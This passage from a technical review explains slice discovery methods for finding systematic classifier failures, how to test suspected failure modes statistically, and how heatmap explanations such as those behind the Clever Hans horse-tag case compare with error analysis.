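Several methods differ from Domino in how they use the errors. Spotlight searches the embedding for one region where the average loss is high, then looks for another. Each region must have a minimum size, usually 2% of the data, so that Spotlight doesn't return only a handful of bad mistakes. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that the loss does not distinguish a miss from a false alarm, so one Spotlight slice can mix the two. GEORGE compresses the embedding, for instance to two dimensions, and clusters the examples of each class separately. PlaneSpot also forms clusters but uses the classifier's predicted probabilities as well.

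Barlow, a method by Singla and colleagues, extends rules like Slice Finder's to images. Its attributes are the features of a robust network, one trained to give the same answer when someone makes small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. People can recognise these features more easily than those of an ordinary network. Barlow selects the 20 features most informative about whether the classifier was wrong, then builds a decision tree at most three levels deep. Each path through the tree is a rule such as "feature 1456 is below 0.364".

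To find out what the feature means, a person looks at the images that activate it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the images altered to strengthen it. Feature 1456 seems to respond to the buckles on purses. A standard ImageNet classifier got 30.9% of the images labelled "purse" wrong, but 41.8% of those with a low value for this feature, which implies an error rate of about 21% on the rest. In a study of 1,200 features, there were fewer than 1% for which most crowd workers said that none of the visual aids helped, though this doesn't show that people interpreted the features correctly.

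Barlow therefore uses interpretability tools to describe groups of errors. However, it applies them to the robust network, which may not be the network being examined. In that case, Singla and colleagues say, the features count as attributes of the data. In addition, the purse result comes from ImageNet's training set, which has about 1,300 images per class, while the validation set has 50. At an error rate of 31%, 50 images would give only about 15 errors for building a tree.

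Yu and colleagues' algorithm directly maximises the coherence of a slice. They link each image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding and define a slice's manifold compactness as the average number of links from a member to other members. Variance is a simpler measure of similarity, but it can rank slices in the wrong order. Among the celebrity photographs, blond men had a higher variance than blond people in general, which implies that their images are less alike, even though they are the more specific group. Blond men also had a higher compactness, which correctly identifies them as the more coherent group.

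The algorithm gives each example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ × wⱼ × qᵢⱼ,

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first term favours high loss, the second favours examples that are linked to each other, and λ sets the balance. A limit on the total weight fixes the size of the slice. Yu and colleagues tested the method on 886 publicly available settings from Domino's benchmark, with these values of precision-at-10:

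| Method | Correlation | Rare | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

The method also had the highest compactness, but this is weak evidence because the method is designed to maximise compactness. The precision figures are better evidence because they depend on slices defined in advance. The comparison did not include the confusion-matrix baseline, so it does not show whether the new method is better than reading the false alarms on correlation slices.

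Since the method needs only a loss for each example, it also works for tasks other than classification. When applied to a detector for driving scenes, it found a slice of pedestrians at night. The detector's average precision, where higher is better, was 53.8% on that slice and 71.4% on pedestrians overall.

### Starting from descriptions

All of these methods except Slice Finder and SliceLine group examples first and describe the groups afterwards. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2024) argues for the reverse order, because images that lie close together in an embedding need not share a meaning, so a good description of the group may not exist. PRIME first tags each image with what it shows, then looks for the smallest combinations of tags whose presence lowers accuracy. The tags turn the images into a table, which can be searched much as census data is.

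However, tags express relationships poorly. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" do not show which object is hiding the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use whole sentences instead in *GH-ESD*, a method for object detectors, which locate each object in an image, and for networks that outline objects. A language model lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", using general knowledge and captions of the images. A vision–language model then scores how well each object matches each condition, from 0 to 1.

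The method keeps a condition only if errors become more common as objects match it more closely. It uses objects with a match score above 0.5, fits a line to the errors in each of many overlapping score ranges, and requires the steepest slope to exceed 0.2. In one example, "dumpsters that resemble trucks" passed this test and "very distant cars" did not. Taking the steepest of many slopes makes it easier for a false trend to appear by chance, but an alternative test based on rank correlation performed about equally well, even after a correction for the number of conditions.

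Zhang and colleagues built their own benchmark from more than 12,000 images. Three researchers defined the slices after studying the errors of several networks, and annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning objects to them. On the object-detection part, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, a recent method based on tags. GH-ESD also produced 102 slices, compared with HiBug2's 3,666. The benchmark is easier than real error analysis in one respect, because the team removed unrelated mistakes by replacing every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer.

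Most of the result came from the language model's general knowledge. Conditions from that source alone scored 0.62, while those from captions alone scored 0.21. The method may therefore work less well on failures that nobody would expect. The slices can still help repair a model. When the team retrained a detector with extra weight on bicycles hidden behind people, its average precision on bicycles rose to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary retraining on images of bicycles and 27.2% before retraining.

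### Reports, metadata and named concepts

Medical images often come with text that an embedding can include. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, applied Domino's mixture model to chest X-rays, the radiologists' reports and the technical metadata stored with each image. They trained classifiers with a known weakness and compared the embeddings by precision-at-10:

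| Embedding | Spurious correlation | Rare | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| All errors, no grouping | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Metadata alone worked best for the rare slice, which consisted of X-rays taken from the side, because the metadata record the direction of the view. When a recorded attribute defined the failure mode, adding the image to the embedding made the results worse. With wrong labels, half of the embeddings were no better than using all the errors without grouping them.

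The spurious correlation was in a classifier for collapsed lungs, which had learned to associate tubes and other devices with healthy lungs, the opposite of the usual chest-drain problem. To name the slices, Liu and colleagues looked for words that were more common in the records of misclassified X-rays than in those of correctly classified X-rays of the same class. They consistently found words such as "tube" and "line".

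The scores in this setting are less convincing than the words. The framework returned up to five slices and was scored on its best one, while the baseline had only one group. If 47% of the errors had the relevant property, the best of five random groups of ten would contain between six and seven such errors on average. The score of 0.567 for images alone is therefore hard to distinguish from chance.

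*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) again uses the network's internals, but in a network designed to be readable, called a concept bottleneck model. This model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as a bird's size and beak shape, and then predicts the class from these concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers and groups the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts. It names each group, or slice, after the concepts that would most change the group's membership if altered.

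In one slice, the model wrongly predicted the concept "medium size" for land birds and classified them as waterbirds. About 94% of the birds labeled "medium size" were waterbirds. Most waterbirds in this dataset also appear in front of water, but the background alone doesn't explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. Grouping similar images would not have revealed the role of the "medium size" concept.

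When the concept and class predictors were trained together, CB-SLICE had a precision-at-10 of 0.83 to 1.00 on four datasets, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino. This is consistent with the 2022 finding about activations, because an ordinary classifier's activations are not named or trained to match human concepts. CB-SLICE also had a considerable advantage because its concepts included the attributes that defined the known slices, such as blond hair and the background of the bird photographs. A failure mode that no concept describes would be harder to find, and a developer whose network has no concept layer must train a new model before using CB-SLICE.

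### Choosing an embedding and a grouping method

The published scores are a poor guide to how well a method will do on new data. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds, Zhang and colleagues report a precision-at-10 of 1.00 for Domino, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 for an ordinary network. One likely reason is that they used different held-out data. In the official validation set, bird and background are not linked, so many images show the combinations on which a network fails. Konforti and colleagues replaced this set with a sample from the training data, where these combinations are rare. Their version is closer to the situation of a developer who doesn't know about the problem in advance.

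Precision-at-10 also covers only the first ten examples. In the same test on the ordinary network, about half of the top ten examples in the Domino slice belonged to the known slice, but only 5% of the full Domino slice did. Reading further down the list is therefore worthwhile before concluding what a slice contains.

For the wildlife cameras, the easiest first step is to list combinations of recorded details such as the hour, the camera and the weather. These slices need no interpretation. The next step is to read the cells of the confusion matrix, which is the best-supported way to find a spurious correlation. For failures tied to details that no one recorded, an outside embedding is a better default than the network's own activations if it suits the images, but CLIP might represent infrared night photographs less well than ordinary ones. Written conditions are most useful where the position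 of objects matters, such as when a fox is behind a fence.

Grouping only the errors, as CB-SLICE does, keeps correct answers from obscuring the pattern. In a preliminary run with wrong labels, Liu and colleagues more than doubled precision for most embeddings this way. But because the groups leave out correctly classified photographs, the developer still has to check those too, as in the earlier night example.

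Even when a slice includes successes, its error rate on the data used to find it is too high, because the algorithm chose those examples partly because the network got them wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues avoid this by fitting the slicing functions on the validation set and applying them to the test set. A developer who wants to keep the test set for the final measurement can fit them on the part of the validation set reserved for reading and measure the error rate on the rest.

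## Testing whether a suspected failure mode is real

A slice found by an algorithm is only a hypothesis about where the network fails. Because the search favours examples the network gets wrong, the network may do much better on the whole group that the slice seems to represent.

### How selection exaggerates error rates

Suppose the wildlife network misclassifies 44% of foxes, whether or not they are behind a fence. If the validation set has 50 photographs of foxes behind fences, the network gets about 22 of them wrong. An algorithm that favours errors might return 20 of these 50 photographs, including 17 of the errors. The slice is coherent and has an error rate of 85%, even though fences don't affect the network's accuracy on foxes.

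The highest-scoring of several candidates tends to score above its true value, which statisticians call the winner's curse. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated datasets, picked the highest-scoring candidate in each and calculated an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value from the same data. When there were no real differences to find, fewer than 1% of these intervals contained the true value, compared with 37% for differences between clusters and 36% for groups chosen by a decision tree. When the real differences were large, all three figures were close to 90%. Ordinary intervals calculated after selection are therefore least reliable when there is no failure mode to find.

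Running the algorithm again on new data does not solve the problem, because clusters found in one sample do not define the same clusters in another (Mizui, Shiraishi et al., 2026, *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*). Domino can assign new examples to its existing slices, but its mixture model uses the network's predictions to assign them. A photograph the network got wrong is therefore more likely to join the slice than a similar one it got right, so the slice's measured error rate can still be too high. Describing the slice in words avoids this, because a person can tell whether a fox is behind a fence without knowing the network's answer.

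A description can fit a slice well without identifying a condition in which the model does worse. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues grouped images for which a vision model's predictions were uncertain and selected the sentences that best matched each group. On IDD, a dataset of driving scenes, the sentences fitted an average of 72% of the images in their groups, but only 2% of the sentences described conditions in which the model did worse than average by a set margin. Selecting sentences that distinguished each group from the most similar group of easy images raised that share to between 22% and 38%.

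### A user study of slice discovery

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slices lead people to correct conclusions. They trained a network, without planting any weaknesses in it, to detect objects in everyday photographs from COCO, a public collection. They then produced 60 slices, 12 for each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). For each object, they used held-out photographs that contained it to make four slices with Domino, four with PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four random samples of the photographs in which the network had missed the object.

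The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw the 20 highest-ranked images, with red borders around the errors. They then described one group of images on which the network seemed to do badly and marked the images that matched. This produced 180 hypotheses, three per slice.

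To check a hypothesis, the team used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by their similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the other 44. A hypothesis counted as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 images most similar to "a photo of" the object.

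| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Standard error | 6.7 points | 7.9 points | 6.8 points |
| Images matching the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007), but PlaneSpot's was not (p = 0.38). The difference between Domino and PlaneSpot fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). PlaneSpot groups images by the network's activations, while Domino uses an outside embedding, so there is no sign that looking inside the network helped. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using activations, because the two methods also form groups differently and Domino's embedding came from CLIP, which the team used again to find the test images.

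The share of correct hypotheses depended on how the team chose images. CLIP tended to retrieve clear, unobstructed views. The network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in 58% of all broccoli images. When the team instead compared each group with all images of the object, the overall share of correct hypotheses fell from 51% to 37%. When they also ranked images by how much better they matched the full description than the object's name alone, the share rose to 68%. Domino ranked first and random errors last in all three versions of the test.

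The verdict on each hypothesis is also uncertain. With 15 to 40 matching images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is between 8 and 13 points, so the team probably misjudged some hypotheses near the 20-point threshold. The photographs came from the same collection the algorithms had searched, so some may have been in the slice, which would make a hypothesis seem better supported than it was.

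The coherence of a group, measured by how many of its images matched the hypothesis, did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct (the correlation was 0.06). Of the Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from these two methods. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms, which search for high-error groups and so can pick out just the errors from a larger set of images on which the network does no worse than usual.

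People also interpreted the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one showing broccoli on pizza. All three descriptions differed for 30% of the slices. A team can use such disagreement by having several people describe a slice separately and testing each description.

Two later user studies did not measure whether people's conclusions were correct. In *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025), 13 data scientists used an interactive tool to search a survey of airline passengers for groups on which a classifier made more errors. Eight identified customers outside the airline's loyalty programme, and participants generally found the tool useful. Five wondered whether some of the features they saw were due to chance or spurious correlations. In *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners chose between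 two slice discovery methods on coherence, coverage, insight and overall experience. Johnson and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat such ratings as evidence that the slices are real failure modes.

### Testing a description on fresh examples

The test needs a description precise enough for two people to sort the same photographs the same way. Johnson and colleagues wrote a labelling guide for this. To count as "people feeding a giraffe", a photograph had to show at least one person, with food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth.

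Before looking at any results, the developer should also choose a comparison group and the smallest gap in error rate worth acting on. To test whether fences cause errors on foxes, the developer should compare foxes behind a fence with other foxes. Comparing them with all photographs would show a large gap even if fences had no effect, because the network gets 44% of foxes wrong but only 15% of photographs overall.

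The developer then collects members of the group from data that wasn't used to find the slice, such as the unread part of the validation set. This collection needs to include members that the network got right. Whoever decides which photographs belong should not know the network's answers, since it is tempting to count a doubtful case as a member when the network got it wrong. In the COCO study, the labellers did not know the network's error rate on the images or which method had led to the hypothesis.

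Suppose the unread part contains 900 foxes, 60 of them behind a fence. The network gets 33 of the 60 wrong (55%) and 361 of the other 840 (43%), a gap of 12 points. With error rates e₁ and e₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ examples, the standard error of the gap is

√(e₁(1 − e₁)/n₁ + e₂(1 − e₂)/n₂) ≈ 0.066.

The 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to 25 points. The fence might make no difference, or it might be a serious problem, so the developer needs more examples. With 200 foxes behind fences and the same error rates, the interval would run from 4 to 20 points. That would be good evidence of a gap, but not of a gap as large as the 20 points Johnson and colleagues required.

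Counterexamples also help, such as photographs of foxes behind a fence that the network classified correctly. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should retrieve these, because most existing tools retrieve examples similar to the ones that already support the user's idea. If nearly all the correctly classified photographs were taken by day, the failure mode may be foxes behind a fence at night. The developer has to test this new hypothesis on photographs other than the ones that suggested it.

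Images that only partly fit the description can also help test it. If the description is right, the model should make more errors when the fence covers most of the fox than when it hides only the tail. Zhang and colleagues based their trend test on this idea because a group's high error rate can also come from noisy grouping, or from a vision–language model wrongly judging that an image fits.

### Finding members with a language model

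Collecting members by hand is slow when the group is rare. If 1% of comments on a website concern a particular religion, a person has to read about 4,000 to find 40. Keyword searches are faster but miss many members. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, found that searching hotel reviews for the word "location" retrieved only 6% of the reviews about location. Adding phrases such as "far from" and "neighborhood" raised this to 65%, but only after the team had read 30% of the relevant reviews to find suitable phrases.

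Their alternative, SemSlicer, uses a language model to decide which texts belong to a group, an approach they call semantic slicing. It first turns a short description into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?" A person or a language model can then refine the wording. In its most accurate automatic version, SemSlicer selects eight varied texts from the dataset and has a strong model (GPT-4 Turbo in the tests) answer the question for each. It then gives these worked examples to a smaller, cheaper model, which answers the question for every text in the dataset.

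The model labels the whole dataset, so the developer does not have to rely on the examples a search engine ranks highest, which caused the problem with broccoli. Labelling 6,000 comments took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members were already known. They measured its F1 score, which is high only if most of the selected texts belong to the group and most of the group's members are selected. The average was 72% for the automatic version and 76% when a person edited the instructions. This was enough to find all seven groups on which a classifier's accuracy was significantly below average.

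SemSlicer's selection produced one false alarm, for comments about gay people, both hateful and harmless. The classifier was right on only 63.8% of the texts SemSlicer selected for this group, compared with 69.4% of texts overall, but it was right on 70.6% of the texts that truly belonged to the group.

Mistakes about membership usually make a gap look smaller. If a share q of the selected examples really belong, and the rest are typical of the other data, then

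measured gap = q × true gap.

A true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12 if only 60% of the selected texts belong. Selection errors can also create a false gap, as in the false alarm, if the wrongly selected or missing texts are unusually hard or easy. Checking a random sample of the selected texts gives an estimate of q, the fraction that belong, and checking some of the rejected texts can reveal what the model is missing.

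Reading the selected texts may also show that the description needs changing. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and received many that only contained gendered pronouns. The researcher realised they wanted texts about imbalances of power, changed the description, and was satisfied with most of the new results.

### Correcting for the number of slices searched

Suppose a network has an error rate of 10%, and a slice of 40 examples contains 12 errors instead of the expected 4. If the slice were no harder than the rest of the data, the probability of 12 or more errors would be

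Σₖ₌₁₂⁴⁰ C(40, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0004.

This seems convincing if it was the only slice examined. But suppose the algorithm searched 200 slices and reported the worst. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. The slice fails this stricter test, although it would have passed with 13 errors.

The correction makes real failure modes easier to miss. If a slice's true error rate is 30%, three times the average, a sample of 40 has only a 42% chance of containing the 13 errors the corrected test requires. If the developer instead uses the search to choose one hypothesis and tests it on 40 fresh examples, no correction is needed. Eight errors are then enough, because a slice with the average error rate has only a 4.2% chance of producing eight or more. A slice with a true error rate of 30% has a 94% chance of doing so.

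Bonferroni correction also doesn't remove the bias in the estimated error rate. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, one candidate was truly better than the others, but a different one sometimes came first by chance. In those cases, the Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the true value only 81% of the time, and the uncorrected intervals never did.

A developer with many hypotheses may accept a few false alarms and control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported slices that are false alarms. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that this standard suits flagging groups that need attention, because a false flag does less harm than wrongly certifying that a model works well on a group. Controlling the rate at 10% means roughly 90% of the flagged groups should really exceed the chosen gap.

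The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × q / m,

where k is its position in the list, m is the number of tests and q is the acceptable false discovery rate. It reports the slices up to and including that position. With 200 tests and q = 0.10, the threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.0005, so the slice with 12 errors in 40 passes. Overlapping slices can call for a stricter version, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, which holds however the tests depend on each other. For 200 tests its thresholds are about six times lower, and the same slice could fail.

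In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) combined this stricter correction with fresh data. They split each dataset into four equal parts to train a classifier, search for subgroups, test them and evaluate the results. The test compared a subgroup's AUC with the AUCs of 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance.

Siegl and colleagues ran a plain search on five datasets and took the five subgroups with the lowest AUC from each. Only one of the 25 passed. These subgroups had an average of 22 to 29 members, close to the minimum of 20. A group this small can fail even if its weakness is real, because there is too little data to confirm it. When they changed the search to favour larger, better-balanced groups and avoid redundant ones, between 22 and 99 of the top 100 passed on each of the four larger datasets, but none of 41 passed on the smallest.

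### Reusing the validation set

Data become less fresh with each hypothesis tested on them. Rewording a failed hypothesis and retesting it on the same photographs is especially risky, because the new wording can fit chance patterns in that sample.

The developer should record every hypothesis tested, including those that failed, and count them all when correcting for multiple tests. Benjamini and Hochberg's method requires the total number of tests in advance, which the developer rarely knows when choosing each test based on earlier results. Chung and colleagues therefore use alpha-investing in Slice Finder. This method sets an initial allowance for false alarms, then reduces it with each test and increases it after each significant result. Early tests of unlikely ideas can use up the allowance, so it is best to test the most promising hypotheses first.

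The developer can also divide the unread examples into batches and open a new batch for each round of tests and after each repair. The test set should still be saved for the final measurement.

### Separating a cause from a correlate

Even a well-confirmed gap does not show that the property in the description causes the errors. Foxes behind fences may also be further from the camera, or most of the fences may be at one badly lit site. If the network does badly at fenced sites, its users should not rely on it there, whatever the cause. But the developer needs to know the cause to repair the network, because adding more photographs of fences will not help much if the real problem is poor lighting.

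A simple check is to drop one condition from the description at a time. Sivaraman and colleagues did this with a public dataset that contains two language-model responses to each prompt. Both responses were unsafe for 84% of the prompts that included words about law enforcement as well as words such as "law". The rate was 80% among all prompts with the law-enforcement words and 52% among all those with words such as "law". The law-enforcement words accounted for most of the pattern, but the comparison could not separate them from other features that usually accompany them, such as requests for help in evading the police.

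Matching helps control for recorded features. The developer can compare error rates on fox photos with and without a fence, taken by the same camera at the same hour. If the gap disappears, it was probably due to the site or the light rather than the fence.

The most direct test is a counterfactual edit, which changes only one thing in the input. Suppose the developer removes the fence from 100 photographs of foxes, 55 of which the network got wrong. After the edit, 29 of the wrong answers become right and 4 of the right answers become wrong. If the fence had no effect, changes in the two directions should be about equally common, so 29 against 4 is strong evidence that the fence, or something the edit removed with it, was causing errors.

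Retouching a photograph can itself change the network's answer, so the developer should also make a control edit, such as repainting an equally large patch of grass. If the control edit corrects 6 answers and spoils 5, retouching alone does not explain the improvement from removing the fence. The 26 errors that remain after the fence is removed need another explanation.

Edits test whether a feature caused a particular mistake, while group comparisons test whether the model is less accurate on examples with that feature. The distractors that Wu and colleagues studied, for example, seem to have caused individual mistakes without making the model markedly less accurate on passages that contained them. A developer therefore needs to measure both the accuracy gap on fresh examples and the effect of the edit to call something a failure mode and explain it.

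## Explanations compared with examples in image classifiers

A developer can find a slice, confirm its error rate on fresh examples and test the cause of the errors by editing images, all without looking inside the network. It is therefore not obvious what an explanation adds. Philosophers have argued about the value of explanations in general, and several research teams have measured how much explanations help people who work with image classifiers.

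### Krishnan's argument against interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the demand for interpretable algorithms is misdirected, partly because "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a particular technical feature provides it. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying an algorithm's decisions or preventing discrimination. Krishnan would rather discuss these ends directly, because interpretability is only one possible way to achieve them and treating it as the problem to be solved hides the alternatives.

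Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, list three goals that Krishnan considers: justifying a model, dealing with bias and discrimination, and combining the model's judgement with a person's. Held-out data can help with all three, even if nobody understands how the network reaches its answers. A low error rate on fresh examples is a reason to believe a classifier's answers, and comparing the error rates for men and women tests for one kind of discrimination. A doctor who knows that a classifier often misses collapsed lungs when there is no chest drain knows when to distrust it.

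Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing *Against Interpretability*, quotes an analogy in which someone asks a person why they gave an answer and hears an account of the person's neurons firing. The account may be true, but it is no reason to accept the answer. Similarly, the pathway an image triggers in a neural network causes the output but does not necessarily justify it. Krishnan does not claim that these arguments are decisive enough to abandon the concept of interpretability.

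The distinction between causes and justifications matters less to someone looking for faults. In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) call for more work on explanations that help developers question a model and fix its bugs, rather than explanations oriented towards human values. A heatmap showing that a hospital's logo caused a diagnosis reveals a fault, because the logo does not justify the diagnosis.

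Beisbart and Räz reply that Krishnan's conclusion is "too quick". They argue that understanding a model may be valuable in itself and may serve many purposes, as money does. However, a tool that serves many purposes can still be worse at each than a more specialised one, so their reply does not show that explanations are a good way to find failure modes.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) argues more specifically that bias and fairness metrics measure only known attributes. A metric for gender bias requires data on gender, which developers may be unable to obtain, and no metric covers a bias that nobody anticipated. This is a good objection to relying on a fixed list of metrics, but a weaker one to slice discovery, which can group images by properties that no one recorded.

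A more serious problem for error analysis is that held-out data usually share the training data's spurious correlations. Suppose a task has two classes, and some feature disagrees with the label in a share s of the examples. A network that relies entirely on the feature will have an accuracy of 1 − s, and a held-out set of n examples will contain about n × s of its failures. With 8,000 photographs and s = 0.1%, the accuracy is 99.9% and there are only eight failures to learn from. If the feature and the label always agree, there are no failures, however many photographs the developer collects from the same source.

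This shows a limit of held-out data, but it does not prove that explanations are necessary, because the developer could also collect photographs from a new source or edit the existing ones. Either approach is much easier if the developer already suspects a particular feature.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The standard example is a classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 categories of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural model that summarises local patterns in an image. The other was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier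 and 81.6% for the network.

The team explained individual decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the classifier's output and works backwards, dividing the output among the parts of the model that contributed to it, until every pixel p has a relevance score Rₚ. The scores add up to the output for the image x:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x).

In the network's heatmaps, the most relevant pixels were on the horse and its rider. In the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps, the most relevant pixels were often in the lower left corner, where some photographs had a tag naming their source. The team then looked through the collection and found such tags on about 20% of the horse images. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the photographs came from Flickr, and neither the organisers of the PASCAL VOC competition nor its participants had noticed the tags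 for many years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the explanation by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse image, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network, which the team attributes partly to what the network had learned from ImageNet.

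However, neural networks can make the same mistake. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that the watermark in a horse image also had high relevance for VGG16, a neural network trained on the same collection.

The heatmap suggested the tag as a cause, and the image edits showed that the classifier depended on it. The edits did not require access to the classifier's internals, so anyone who had thought of the tag could have made them without a heatmap.

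### Whether slicing would have found the tag

Slicing by the presence of the tag would probably have revealed part of the problem. Suppose the classifier detected 98% of the horses with a tag and 75% of those without. With tags on 20% of the horse images, it would detect

0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 75% = 79.6%

of all horses. The gap between the two groups is 23 points, which is easy to see, although a search that compares each slice with the overall average would find a gap of only 4.6 points.

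The tag would also be hard to notice by looking through the errors. In this example, only about 2% of the missed horses have a tag, compared with 25% of the detected ones. Someone who looked only at the misses would see ordinary horse photographs with nothing obvious in common. The radiologist in the chest-drain case had an advantage, because a drain has a medical meaning and an expert is likely to notice its absence, while a line of text in the corner of a photograph is easy to ignore.

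The classifier also detects horses where there are none. Measuring this error requires photographs with a tag but no horse, and the held-out data had few, if any, because the tags were distinctive to horse images. A developer would have had to create them, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the sports car.

The test scores did contain a clue. The neural network's average precision was between 13 and 35 points higher than the Fisher vector classifier's on each of the five other animal categories (birds, cats, cows, dogs and sheep), but on horses the difference was about one point. The weaker classifier's good result on horses was a reason to look through the horse images. The clue is ambiguous, though, because many of those images show riding competitions, and the classifier also used the hurdles.

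A heatmap can reveal the tag even in an image that the classifier labels correctly, whereas error analysis needs examples that the classifier gets wrong. This advantage matters most when a spurious correlation is so reliable that it causes almost no errors in the held-out data.

### Grouping heatmaps

Heatmaps take as long to read as errors do, and Lapuschkin and colleagues describe looking through them one by one as laborious and costly. Their remedy resembles slice discovery. A method called SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image of a category and clusters the heatmaps, so that each cluster contains images for which the classifier relied on similar regions. A person then examines the clusters. For horses, SpRAy found four:

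- a horse and rider
- a tag in an upright photograph
- a tag in a wide photograph
- hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions

It also revealed a flaw in the neural network that the team had missed when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. The network accepts only square images, so the software had extended the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. In aeroplane photographs, this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to treat the strips as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing how the software filled in the edges strongly affected the network's output.

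The held-out photographs had gone through the same software, so the network's accuracy on them did not reveal the problem. Changing the edges is again a simple black-box test, but few developers would think to try it.

If someone has drawn a box around each object, a simpler calculation can show which categories to examine first. The team divided the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it, counting only pixels with positive relevance. A high ratio means the classifier relied heavily on the surroundings. For boats, the Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on water, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. A high ratio does not always indicate a fault, since a boat's surroundings can be a legitimate clue.

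The horse and aeroplane cases show that heatmaps can lead experts to a flaw they did not know about. Lapuschkin and colleagues chose these cases as demonstrations, so they are not evidence of how often this happens. Controlled experiments are better suited to measuring how much explanations help.

### Judging predictions with heatmaps or similar images

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heatmaps with example images. They recruited 320 people online and asked them whether a network's answers were right. Each person saw a photograph, the label chosen by a network called ResNet-34, and the network's confidence in that label. Some saw nothing more, while others also saw one of these aids:

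- a heatmap from GradCAM, which uses the network's activations and gradients
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most support the label
- a heatmap from a separate network that marks the most prominent object and knows nothing about ResNet-34
- the three most similar training images with the predicted label

Half of the participants judged everyday ImageNet photographs, and the other half judged dog breeds. The network had classified a third of the images correctly and misclassified another third. The rest were adversarial images, which the team had altered slightly to make the network fail.

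| Aid | ImageNet accuracy | Dog breed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, participants did significantly better with similar images than with GradCAM or the prominent-object heatmap. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, even though one contained no information about the classifier. On dogs, participants were significantly less accurate with similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone. Most were not dog experts, and seeing three pictures of a nearly identical breed could convince them that a wrong label was right.

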